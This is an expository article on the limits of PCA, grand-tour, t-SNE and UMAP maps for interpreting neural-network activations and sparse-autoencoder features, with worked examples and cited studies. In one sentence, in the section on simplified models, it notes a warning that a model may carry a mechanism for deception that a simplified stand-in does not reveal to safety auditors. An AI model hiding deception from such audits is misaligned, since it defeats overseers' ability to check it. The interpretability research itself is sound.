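A second PCA plane isn't an independent view, and the 3.91% rate doesn't apply to it. Both planes come from the same data, and by construction the points vary less along the second. Ning and colleagues reduced their models' activations to six components and plotted all 15 pairs. Each component appears in five of the 15 plots, so two points that are close in every plot are close in only six coordinates.

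Each dot in the extra pictures stood for a position in the text, averaged over samples and layers. In GPT-2, the dots formed an orderly pattern in all 15 pictures. In LLaMa, the early positions formed a long tail in the pictures made from the leading components, but a shapeless cloud in those made from later ones. Ning and colleagues take this as a sign that LLaMa's pattern occupies fewer dimensions than GPT-2's.

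PCA does much better when researchers keep dozens of components instead of only the few they can plot. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers used sequences generated by a hidden random process and tried to read the statistically correct belief about that process from a model's activations. About 64 to 128 components held most of the information that a linear readout could find, though harder inference problems needed more. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that one simple kind of readout detected rhetorical questions about as well from the first 64 components as from the full space. Both results concern a property the researchers had already chosen to look for. They don't show that two components are enough, or that 64 would preserve a property nobody has thought of.

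### The grand tour

The grand tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, replaces a single view with an animation. If the data form a matrix $X$ with one row per point and $p$ columns, each frame shows

$$Y_t = X A_t$$

where $A_t$ is a $p \times 2$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. The software chooses a series of random planes and moves smoothly from each to the next. Points that coincide from only one angle drift apart as the cloud turns, while real neighbours stay together.

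In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) used this technique on small image classifiers. Each classifier's last layer had ten outputs, its confidence in each of ten classes, so every image was a point in ten dimensions. The points varied by similar amounts along many axes. PCA therefore helped little, since each of the first two components captured not much more variation than the third.

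One of their classifiers sorted pictures of clothing and confused sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. Using the tour and dragging the axes by hand, the team found a projection in which these images formed a triangle, with most of the points near its edges. This meant the network usually confused two kinds of shoe at a time, and rarely all three. Pullovers, coats and shirts also formed a triangle, but the points filled the middle, so the network was confusing all three.

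The tour also revealed a case of false closeness. Li and colleagues altered 89 images of the digit 8 until a network classified them as 0. In the last layer, the altered images ended up with the genuine zeros. One step earlier in the network, they stayed nearer the boundary between the two classes and formed a plane of their own. Viewing this earlier layer separated the altered images from the zeros, which rotating the view of the last layer might never have done.

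Language models have far more than ten dimensions. A tour eventually comes near every possible view, but this can take a very long time. By the formula above, a random plane has probability $(3/4)^{(d-2)/2}$ of showing two points at more than half their true distance, which is about 32% in 10 dimensions and about $10^{-48}$ in 768.

In practice, people use PCA to reduce the dimensions before the tour, as *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) describes. The tour then can't show anything in the discarded components. That procedure also rescales the remaining components to have equal variance, so distances in the animation no longer put a lower limit on distances in the original space. Guided tours avoid some of the wait for an informative view by searching for views that score highly on a chosen measure, such as visible clusters. But a search through enough views can find apparent clusters in random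 data, so the views it selects aren't independent evidence. *dtour* (2026) presents software that combines random, guided and manual tours and can handle a million points. The software makes tours more practical but doesn't change the odds that a random view is informative.

### When a flattened model stops matching the real one

Researchers also use low-dimensional pictures to explain how a network works, assuming that the directions they can see are the ones that matter. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by projecting vectors inside the network onto fewer dimensions and running the network with the projected vectors.

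Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. It does this with attention, which compares a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier token and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and found their leading directions with singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. They then projected every key and query in the second layer onto the first few of these directions before the model compared them.

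With just four dimensions, the flattened model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On sequences with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the flattened model often disagreed with it. The leading directions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which were enough for the familiar patterns. The new patterns required finer distinctions that the projection had removed.

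The result partly held for models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java and flattened one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) at a time. The flattened models agreed with the originals more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but agreement did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java. The effect was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

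A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues forced all the attention in the bracket models onto the single best-matching token, the simplified models did slightly better than the originals on deeply nested sequences. The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large models is unclear.

They suggested two reasons why the projections failed. The leading directions might suit only the data used to find them, or the model might represent some important features too weakly for those directions to capture. The network with an easy and a hard property supports the second explanation.

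*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first. It studies SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. On new kinds of text, such as financial filings, different directions carried most of the activity, so feature directions learned from earlier text no longer lined up with them. Lim and colleagues rotated the features' decoder directions towards the newly active ones, then adjusted them to fit about 2,000 new activations.

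The test removed the 32 most important features for each prediction and measured how far the model's score for that prediction fell. A larger fall indicates a more faithful explanation. For a GPT-2 transcoder on prompts designed to cause hallucinations, the full method raised this measure from 0.74 to 0.96. The rotation alone aligned the directions perfectly but lowered the measure to 0.44, so matching the geometry wasn't enough to make the explanations more faithful. For an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the full method raised the measure only from 0.789 to 0.794.

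Other later results are mixed. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE features were worse than simple linear readouts of the full activations at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether SAE features and full-activation readouts that detect if a question is answerable also work on new datasets. Both transferred unevenly. More encouragingly, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reported that researchers could use models' internal activity on familiar data to predict which rule the models would follow on unfamiliar data.

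A mismatch between a model and a simplified stand-in for it could matter a great deal in a safety audit. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

### Why not just compute the distance?

Astronomers need parallax because they can't see directly how far away a star is, but a researcher who can run a model has every coordinate of every activation and can calculate the exact distance between any two points. For 10,000 points in 768 dimensions, comparing all the pairs takes about 38 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. The SAE that Lim and colleagues used on Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 features with 4,096 coordinates each, and a modern graphics processor could compare all 8 billion pairs in under a minute.

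This objection is correct for any pair of points that someone has already chosen. In the example above, four random views still leave 117 false pairs, while a direct calculation leaves none. Many random views can at best approximate that calculation. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) explains that a projection onto $k$ random dimensions preserves, on average, $k/d$ of the squared distance. Multiplying the squared projected distance by $d/k$ therefore estimates the true squared distance. With 100 random planes, the estimated distance would typically be off by about 5%. This estimate can save time with enormous collections, but few feature maps are large enough to need it.

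Changing the view is more useful for finding out what to calculate. *n dimensional interactive scatter plot ndisp*, a post about a tool that extends the grand tour, cites Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost identical averages, variances and correlations but look very different when plotted. Similarly, a researcher reading a table of the distances between the clothing images would probably not have noticed that one of the two triangles was empty in the middle, even though the distances contained all the information about both triangles. Once someone has seen such a pattern, they can check it in the full space.

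A direct calculation also requires choosing a distance measure. In GPT-2, the component with 97% of the variance dominates ordinary distances between first tokens and all other tokens, so a researcher may want to remove it before measuring.

Finally, the stored coordinates describe only the inputs that the researcher has run. An exact distance between two of the bracket models' keys on familiar sequences wouldn't have shown how the models would use the small differences between keys on new sequences. Rotating a picture of the coordinates adds no new measurements. An astronomer gets new measurements by waiting six months for Earth to move, and the nearest equivalent for a model is to run it on a different kind of input and measure the pair again.

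## t-SNE and UMAP maps: why changing the view is not enough

Feature maps are usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. These algorithms record which points are near each other in the original space, then move dots around a page until the dots have roughly the same neighbours. Unlike a PCA picture, the resulting map has no viewing direction, so we can't turn it to see the points from another angle.

### How t-SNE places the dots

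Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. Given $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it looks for a position $y_i$ on the page for each of them. It begins by turning the distances from each point $i$ into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-|x_j - x_i|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-|x_k - x_i|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

$P_{j|i}$ is the chance of picking point $j$ in a random draw that favours the points nearest to $i$, and a smaller width $\sigma_i$ favours them more strongly. If $\sigma_i$ is 1 and the only other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from $i$, their probabilities are about 81%, 18% and 1%.

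The user doesn't set the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, often 30, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until

$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} P_{j|i} \log_2 P_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. Ten equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 10, and the three unequal ones above give about 1.7. Points in crowded regions get small widths and isolated points get large ones, so they all end up with the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm then combines the probabilities for the two directions, which makes them sum to 1 over all ordered pairs:

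$$P_{ij} = \frac{P_{j|i} + P_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Similarity on the page follows a different formula:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + |y_i - y_j|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + |y_k - y_l|^2)^{-1}}$$

The term $1/(1 + |y_i - y_j|^2)$ falls to a hundredth of its maximum at a distance of about 10, whereas a standard bell curve does so at about 3. This slower decline, called a heavy tail, lets moderately distant points spread out on the page, which has far less room around each point than a high-dimensional space does.

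Finally, the algorithm moves the dots to make $Q$ match $P$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This measure penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing false neighbours together. If $P_{ij}$ is 0.01 and $Q_{ij}$ is 0.0001, two true neighbours are far apart on the page, and the pair adds 0.046 to the sum. If the values are swapped, the two points are false neighbours, and the pair lowers the sum by 0.0005. False neighbours are penalised only indirectly, because the $Q_{ij}$ sum to 1 and a high value for a false pair leaves less for the true ones.

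The algorithm reduces the divergence in small steps, moving each dot against the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{(P_{ij} - Q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)}{1 + |y_i - y_j|^2}$$

Each dot moves towards dots that are too far from it and away from dots that are too close. Most programs begin with a phase called early exaggeration, which multiplies the attraction by a constant such as 12 to pull groups together. The search normally stops at a local minimum, a layout that no small movement improves, so a better layout may exist.

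### What UMAP does differently

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) appeared in 2018 and also balances attraction against repulsion. As Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, explain, it gives each pair a similarity $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 but doesn't make the similarities sum to 1. On the page, similarity is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,|y_i - y_j|^{2b}}$$

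where $a$ and $b$ depend on how tightly the user wants the dots to pack. UMAP then minimises a cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j} \big( -p_{ij} \log q_{ij} - (1 - p_{ij}) \log(1 - q_{ij}) \big)$$

The first term pulls points together and the second pushes them apart. The second term penalises false neighbours directly, because it grows without limit as a pair with $p_{ij} = 0$ gets closer on the page. But UMAP applies this repulsion to only a few randomly chosen pairs at each step, so it can leave some false neighbours in place.

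The spacing within a UMAP cluster also depends on the step size. Islam and Fleischer show that when two dots are very close, a step meant to pull them together can overshoot and leave them farther apart. UMAP therefore shrinks its steps towards zero during a run. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours in the map was 0.56 with shrinking steps and 1.71 with constant ones.

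### Why there is no line of sight

Once PCA's directions are fixed, a point's position in the plot depends only on its own coordinates. In t-SNE, it depends on all the other points too, through the sum in the gradient, so no formula gives a point's position from its coordinates alone.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, developed an approximate way to calculate where one new point would land on an existing map. They held the existing dots still, because they had found that removing a single ordinary point from a dataset of 1,000 to 5,000 points shifts the rest of the map by only about 3 to 7% of its overall size. In one test, they moved a new point in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clouds. Its dot jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way across.

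Unlike a linear projection, a t-SNE map can lengthen distances as well as shorten them, so two nearly identical points can appear in separate clusters. A gap on the map is therefore no more reliable than closeness. Liu and colleagues found a second kind of false gap when the perplexity was too low. The map broke into many small clusters in arbitrary places, even when the data had no clusters.

### How different datasets produce the same map

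Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged. If $D$ is a squared distance and $C$ is the constant, then

$$e^{-(D + C)/2\sigma_i^2} = e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \cdot e^{-D/2\sigma_i^2}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in the numerator of $P_{j|i}$ and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and t-SNE uses nothing else from the data. Multiplying all the distances by a constant has no effect either, because the widths $\sigma_i$ scale by the same constant.

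Suppose the points in two clusters are 1 unit from their own cluster's members and 10 units from the other's. The squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 10,000 to each gives distances of 100.005 and 100.499, so points in different clusters are now only 0.5% farther apart than points in the same one. A common measure of separation is the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.005, and the map doesn't change. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered dataset of $n$ points has "impostors" of this kind in $n-1$ dimensions, with separation as weak as one likes.

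They also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable, but a table of the original distances showed much weaker clusters in the impostor. UMAP moved some of the clusters around, but its maps of the two datasets were otherwise much the same too.

The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. The map doesn't show whether those neighbours are much closer than everything else or barely closer.

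This matters for SAE features because researchers usually scale decoder directions to length 1, and the squared distance between two such directions is $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$. If every cosine similarity between different features shrank to a tenth of its value, each squared distance would become

$$2 - 0.2\cos(u, v) = 0.1\,\big(2 - 2\cos(u, v)\big) + 1.8$$

Each new squared distance is the old one multiplied by a constant, plus a second constant, so t-SNE would draw the same map. Features with a cosine of 0.5 and features with a cosine of 0.05 could therefore look equally close. A dataset with exactly these distances may need more dimensions than the layer has. But when Bergam and colleagues reduced their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, datasets with very different separation still produced similar maps.

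Small changes to the data can also have large effects on the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got very different maps. In another test, they drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. Adding a single point at the average position destroyed the clusters, while a PCA picture hardly changed. In a cloud with that many dimensions, two points are typically about 63 standard deviations apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The new point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and much of their neighbour probability shifted to it. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, though several could change the shape of its clusters.

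t-SNE can hide outliers. It gives every point a total neighbour probability of 1 to divide among the other points, however far away they are, so it pulls even extreme outliers towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues prove that, with many points, no stable t-SNE layout can separate one point from the others by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the group those others form (or 3.3 map units, if that diameter is below 1). In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 diameters. In their test on 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE could likewise place a feature unlike any other in its dictionary inside an ordinary cluster.

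### How much neighbourhood structure fits on a page

Better algorithms could fix some of these problems, but a flat page has its own limits. Suppose a layer has a general feature for computer code, with direction $p$, and many specialised ones, such as features for loops or for error messages. Each specialised direction combines $p$ equally with a component of its own, which is perpendicular to $p$ and to the other features' components. The general feature then has a cosine of 0.71 with each specialised feature, and any two specialised features have a cosine of 0.5. If all the vectors have length 1, the corresponding distances are 0.77 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.9 makes the general feature a neighbour of every specialised one, while no two specialised features are neighbours. A 768-dimensional space has room for 767 such specialised features, but on a page at most five dots can be within a given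 distance of a central dot and farther than that from one another.

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study this problem in general. They represent a dataset as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A map preserves the graph if, for some distance $r$, all neighbours are less than $r$ apart and all other pairs are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link from the map, while a smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap. For $n > 82$, they prove that all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs need a dimension of at least

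$$\frac{\log n - 2\log 2}{2 \log(8/\alpha)}$$

The number of dimensions therefore has to grow with the number of points, whatever algorithm draws the map. However, this explicit bound is weak for datasets of ordinary size. It uses a measure called doubling dimension, which is 3 for a flat page. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is only 1.9 for 10,000 points and doesn't exceed 3 until there are over a million. It is low partly because it covers every kind of space, including curved and irregular ones. For ordinary flat space, Snoeck and colleagues cite a much stronger 1989 result by Reiterman and colleagues, which shows that recovering the links exactly takes at least $n/15$ dimensions for nearly all graphs, or at least 667 dimensions for 10,000 points.

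A critic could reply that most possible graphs, unlike real data, link each point to about half of the others. Snoeck and colleagues also consider graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Most of these still need more dimensions as $n$ grows, but far fewer than the denser graphs do. Some simple graphs, such as a ring, fit on a page perfectly. How badly a page distorts an SAE dictionary therefore depends on the dictionary, so researchers have to measure it.

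False neighbours are also unavoidable when there are many points and few are close in the original space. A 50 by 50 grid divides a square map into 2,500 cells. If the map has 10,000 dots, at most 2,500 can have a cell to themselves, so at least 7,500 share a cell and have another dot within 3% of the map's width. If no two points are close in the original space, each of these 7,500 dots has a false neighbour. Li and Mossel (2026) use this argument in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* to prove that when points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, any map onto a page gives almost all of them a false neighbour.

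They also prove that a useless map can have the lowest divergence, which is the quantity t-SNE minimises. If all the points are the same distance apart, the layout with the lowest divergence puts every dot in the same place. Nearly the same happens for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, if the widths $\sigma_i$ are all equal and the algorithm finds the best possible layout. Neither condition normally holds, because perplexity sets the widths and the search stops at a local minimum. When Li and Mossel ran the standard algorithm on 1,000 points from a 20-dimensional sphere, the dots crowded together during early exaggeration, then spread out again.

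In another experiment, closer to how people use these maps, they kept only points near two opposite ends of the 20-dimensional sphere, which gave two real clusters. t-SNE separated the clusters correctly, but the arrangement within each one was uninformative, and dots that were side by side on the map often represented points that weren't close.

### What reruns can reveal

t-SNE and UMAP usually start from a partly random layout, so researchers can rerun them with another random seed and see which dots stay together. They can also change the perplexity or resample the data. These reruns are the closest equivalent to a second view, and they expose some errors.

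*Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) re-examines a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal. One type of neuron appeared as two separate clusters at the original perplexity of 40, but as a single group at 230. The two clusters were hardly distinguishable by gene activity, which supported the second map.

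But reruns can't reveal a distortion that every run shares. The theorem about impostors covers every perplexity and every layout t-SNE can settle on, so rerunning it with other seeds or perplexities can't distinguish the impostor from the original. Unlike the random planes in the earlier example, reruns of t-SNE aren't independent views, because they use the same data and minimise the same kind of divergence. A pair misplaced in one run is therefore more likely to be misplaced in the next.

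Agreement between runs is also easy to produce artificially, for example by starting every run from the same layout. Islam and Fleischer made UMAP's clusters more consistent across random starts by changing its attractive force. This change makes maps easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

Reruns can also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and the map wrongly cut the sheet in two. They then applied DynamicViz, which resamples the data many times and scores each dot by how much its distances to its neighbours vary across reruns. It flagged the area around the cut, but also both ends of the roll, where there was no cut.

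### Checking a map against the original space

A more direct check compares each dot's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the original space. One common score is trustworthiness, which Venna and Kaski introduced in 2001:

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big( r(i, j) - k \big)$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$, which are the points among its $k$ nearest on the map but not among its $k$ nearest in the original space. The rank $r(i, j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the true nearest neighbour of $i$, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. A map with no false neighbours scores 1.

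A high trustworthiness score can be misleading. Suppose a map has 10,000 dots, and three of each dot's ten nearest neighbours are false, with a true rank of 500. The sum in the formula is then 10,000 × 3 × 490, or 14.7 million, which gives a trustworthiness of 0.985 even though 30% of the neighbours are false. The score is high because the formula measures false neighbours against the worst possible case, in which they would be among the most distant points in the dataset. The share of false neighbours, or the rank of the pair in question, would be more useful for judging whether two particular features are close.

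Computing time is no reason to skip such checks. Heiter et al. (2024) report in *Pattern or Artifact?* that computing all their quality measures for five maps takes about as long as running t-SNE.

Biologists have developed tests that score each dot separately. For each cell, Xia and colleagues' method, scDEED, ranks the nearest half of all cells twice, once by distance on the map and once by distance in the original data. It lists the map distances to the cells in each ranking and calculates the correlation between the two lists. To estimate the scores expected by chance, it shuffles each gene's values among the cells, which destroys any real neighbourhoods, and repeats the calculation. scDEED calls a dot "dubious" if its score is no better than the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it reaches the highest 5%.

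In the original *Hydra* map, 4.77% of the dots were dubious and 92.84% were trustworthy. With the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious dots, 0.51% were dubious and 99.1% were trustworthy. The method also corrected a UMAP map of mouse lung cells, in which a cluster of lymph vessel cells was next to the B cells, a type of immune cell. New settings moved the cluster next to the cells that line blood vessels, whose gene activity is more similar to that of the lymph vessel cells.

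These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, and weaker than the gene activity. A "trustworthy" dot only scored higher than most dots in shuffled data. The score covers half of all cells, so it mainly measures the broad arrangement of the map, and a dot could pass with several false neighbours right beside it. Xia and colleagues also chose the perplexity to minimise the number of dubious dots, so the fall in that number isn't independent evidence of a better map.

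EMBEDR, another such test, calculates each dot's share of the KL divergence and compares it with the values for shuffled data. On the Swiss roll, both EMBEDR and scDEED marked most dots as unreliable, so neither showed where the cut was. Liu and colleagues found the cut with their own score, which measures how far a dot jumps when its original point moves a moderate distance.

They also used this score on a map of photographs built from an image classifier's internal features. The classifier had learned ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the team added pictures of textures, which belonged to none of them. Some textures landed inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Given one misplaced texture and one correctly placed photograph from these clusters, the score would rank the texture as more suspicious about 75% of the time. The score therefore does well above chance but would still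 miss many errors.

The rank-based checks cannot detect an impostor. Trustworthiness depends only on the map and the order of the original distances, which the impostor preserves, so the map gets the same score for both datasets. The same is true of scDEED's correlation. To tell whether a cluster is strongly or barely separated, researchers have to use the distances themselves, for example by computing the silhouette score in the original space.

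### How interpretability researchers use the maps

Researchers at Anthropic published UMAP maps of SAE features from a small language model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that related features tended to group together on both maps.

Li and Michaud's team then tested a similar pattern without relying on the map. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features fired in the same 256-token passages. They grouped the features using only this co-activation. The groups, including one for code and mathematics, formed compact regions on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions.

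To check that the pattern wasn't an artefact of t-SNE, the team clustered the original decoder directions by cosine similarity and measured how well those clusters matched the co-activation groups. The match was 954 standard deviations above what they got with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and its result was 74 standard deviations above what they got with random directions. Chance can't explain the pattern. But with thousands of features, even a modest relationship can be many standard deviations from chance, and the tests concern whole regions of the map, so they don't show that any two adjacent dots are close in the original space.

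Some later tools display the original distances alongside the map. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an explorer for Gemma-2-2B's features with a UMAP view and a second view called a ball mapper. The ball mapper covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, using cosine distance. It draws each ball as a node and links two nodes if their balls share a feature.

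In one example, three features about music albums belonged to the same ball. Two of them were each other's true nearest neighbours, but UMAP had misplaced them. On a larger scale, UMAP showed two main clusters of features for everyday concepts in the middle layers, while the ball mapper showed many smaller ones. These cases show that the problem occurs in real feature maps, but Yan and colleagues don't report how often UMAP misplaces neighbours. The explorer also selects features by their labels, so it can miss a close neighbour with an unexpected label.

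Other researchers run a clustering algorithm on the features and use UMAP to display the result. The clusters don't inherit the map's distortions if the algorithm runs on the original decoder directions rather than on the points' positions on the map.

Some researchers still draw conclusions from these maps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) compares two versions of a model trained to detect suicidal thoughts in online posts. The second version's training data included extra synthetic posts on neglected topics. On UMAP maps of the decoder directions, features for topics such as immigration and family problems formed more compact groups in the second version. The researchers took this as a sign that each feature had become more specific to one topic.

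Ghanadian and colleagues backed this up with a numerical check, comparing the average feature activity for posts on each topic with that for unrelated posts. The cosine distance between the two averages increased for 11 of 13 topics, including from 0.178 to 0.513 for relationship problems. This is evidence that the second version distinguishes the topics better from ordinary text. The check doesn't test whether features that are close on the map have similar directions, which is what the compact groups seem to show. The researchers acknowledge that the clusters may depend on UMAP's settings.

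### The case for using the maps

The strongest argument for t-SNE is that it provably works on some data. As Bergam and colleagues explain, Arora and colleagues (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE will display round, well-separated clusters if the data contain them.

Clusters can count as "well-separated" even when points in different clusters are barely farther apart than points in the same cluster. For round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the result of Arora and colleagues requires the centres to be separated by roughly the fourth root of the dimension, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 8 units. Two points are then typically 90.5 units apart if they are in the same cluster and 90.9 if they are in different clusters. t-SNE can find these clusters because it ignores the large constant that all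 the squared distances share. This same property makes an impostor look strongly clustered and lets t-SNE detect real groups that a reader could easily miss in a table of distances.

t-SNE can also show groups that a flat PCA picture can't. Li and Mossel give an example with ten equally spaced clusters in ten dimensions. t-SNE separated all ten, but the first two principal components did not, since two directions contain only a small part of the differences between the clusters.

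However, the guarantee is only that clustered data will produce a clustered map, so clusters on the map don't prove that the data have any. It also applies to the early exaggeration phase with nonstandard settings, and Li and Mossel found that the layout can change considerably after that phase.

These limits matter much less when a map serves only to suggest hypotheses, because a researcher can check any adjacent pair in the original space and discard it if the two aren't close there. Groups that the map fails to show are harder to catch, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues, which found several real datasets whose clear clusters t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning.

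## Which distance between features counts as the true one

Researchers can check a feature map against the original space only if they agree on what distance means in that space. Astronomers agree on what distance between stars means, but there are at least four reasonable ways to measure the distance between SAE features, and two features can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

### Four candidates

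The usual choice is decoder cosine, $\cos(d_i, d_j)$, which compares the vectors that two features add to the reconstruction. Encoder cosine, $\cos(e_i, e_j)$, compares the directions that help determine when the features fire. (Both are similarities, so a high value means a short distance.)

Co-activation ignores directions and counts how often two features fire on the same inputs. One way to express it is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

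$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which both fire. PMI is 0 if the two fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it rises by 1 each time that rate doubles. The Jaccard index instead divides the number of inputs on which both fire by the number on which at least one does:

$$J(i,j) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

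where $S_i$ is the set of inputs on which feature $i$ fires. These two measures can give very different impressions. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of a million tokens and share 10 of them. That is 1,000 times the overlap that chance predicts, so the PMI is about 10, but the Jaccard index is only 10/190, or 0.05. The features are strongly associated, yet each usually fires without the other.

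The fourth candidate uses the model's outputs to choose the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed it in 2023 and called it the causal inner product. A language model's last step gives each word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that word. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Park and colleagues wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be perpendicular. For directions that a feature adds to the final activation, their choice of metric gives

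$$\cos_C(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. Adding $u$ to the activation changes each word's logit by the dot product of $u$ with that word's vector. This "causal cosine" is therefore the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes that $u$ and $v$ produce. Two features are close if they raise and lower the same words.

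*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, says the causal inner product unifies the geometry of probing and steering. Probing reads a property from an activation, and steering adds a vector to change what the model does.

### How the metric changes the closest pair

For example, a model could have a two-dimensional final activation and four words, with vectors (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The word vectors vary more along the second axis, so $\Sigma$ has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Three features have decoder directions $p = (3, 1)$, $q = (3, -1)$ and $r = (1, 2)$.

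| Pair | Decoder cosine | Causal cosine |
|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | 0.80 | 0 |
| *p* and *r* | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| *q* and *r* | 0.14 | −0.58 |

Features $p$ and $q$ are the closest pair by decoder cosine. But $p$ changes the four logits by 6, 0, 0 and −6, while $q$ changes them by 0, 6, −6 and 0, so the two features affect entirely different words. Feature $r$ changes the logits by 7, −5, 5 and −7. Its effects on the first and last words, the only ones $p$ affects, are close to those of $p$ in direction and size, and $p$ and $r$ are the closest pair by causal cosine.

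The decoder cosines in the table also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every word vector by 3, all the logits stay the same, but the decoder directions become (3, 3), (3, −3) and (1, 6), and their ordinary cosines become 0, 0.81 and −0.58. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that, for any invertible matrix $A$ and fixed vector $\gamma_0$, replacing each word vector $\gamma$ with $A(\gamma - \gamma_0)$ and each final activation $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

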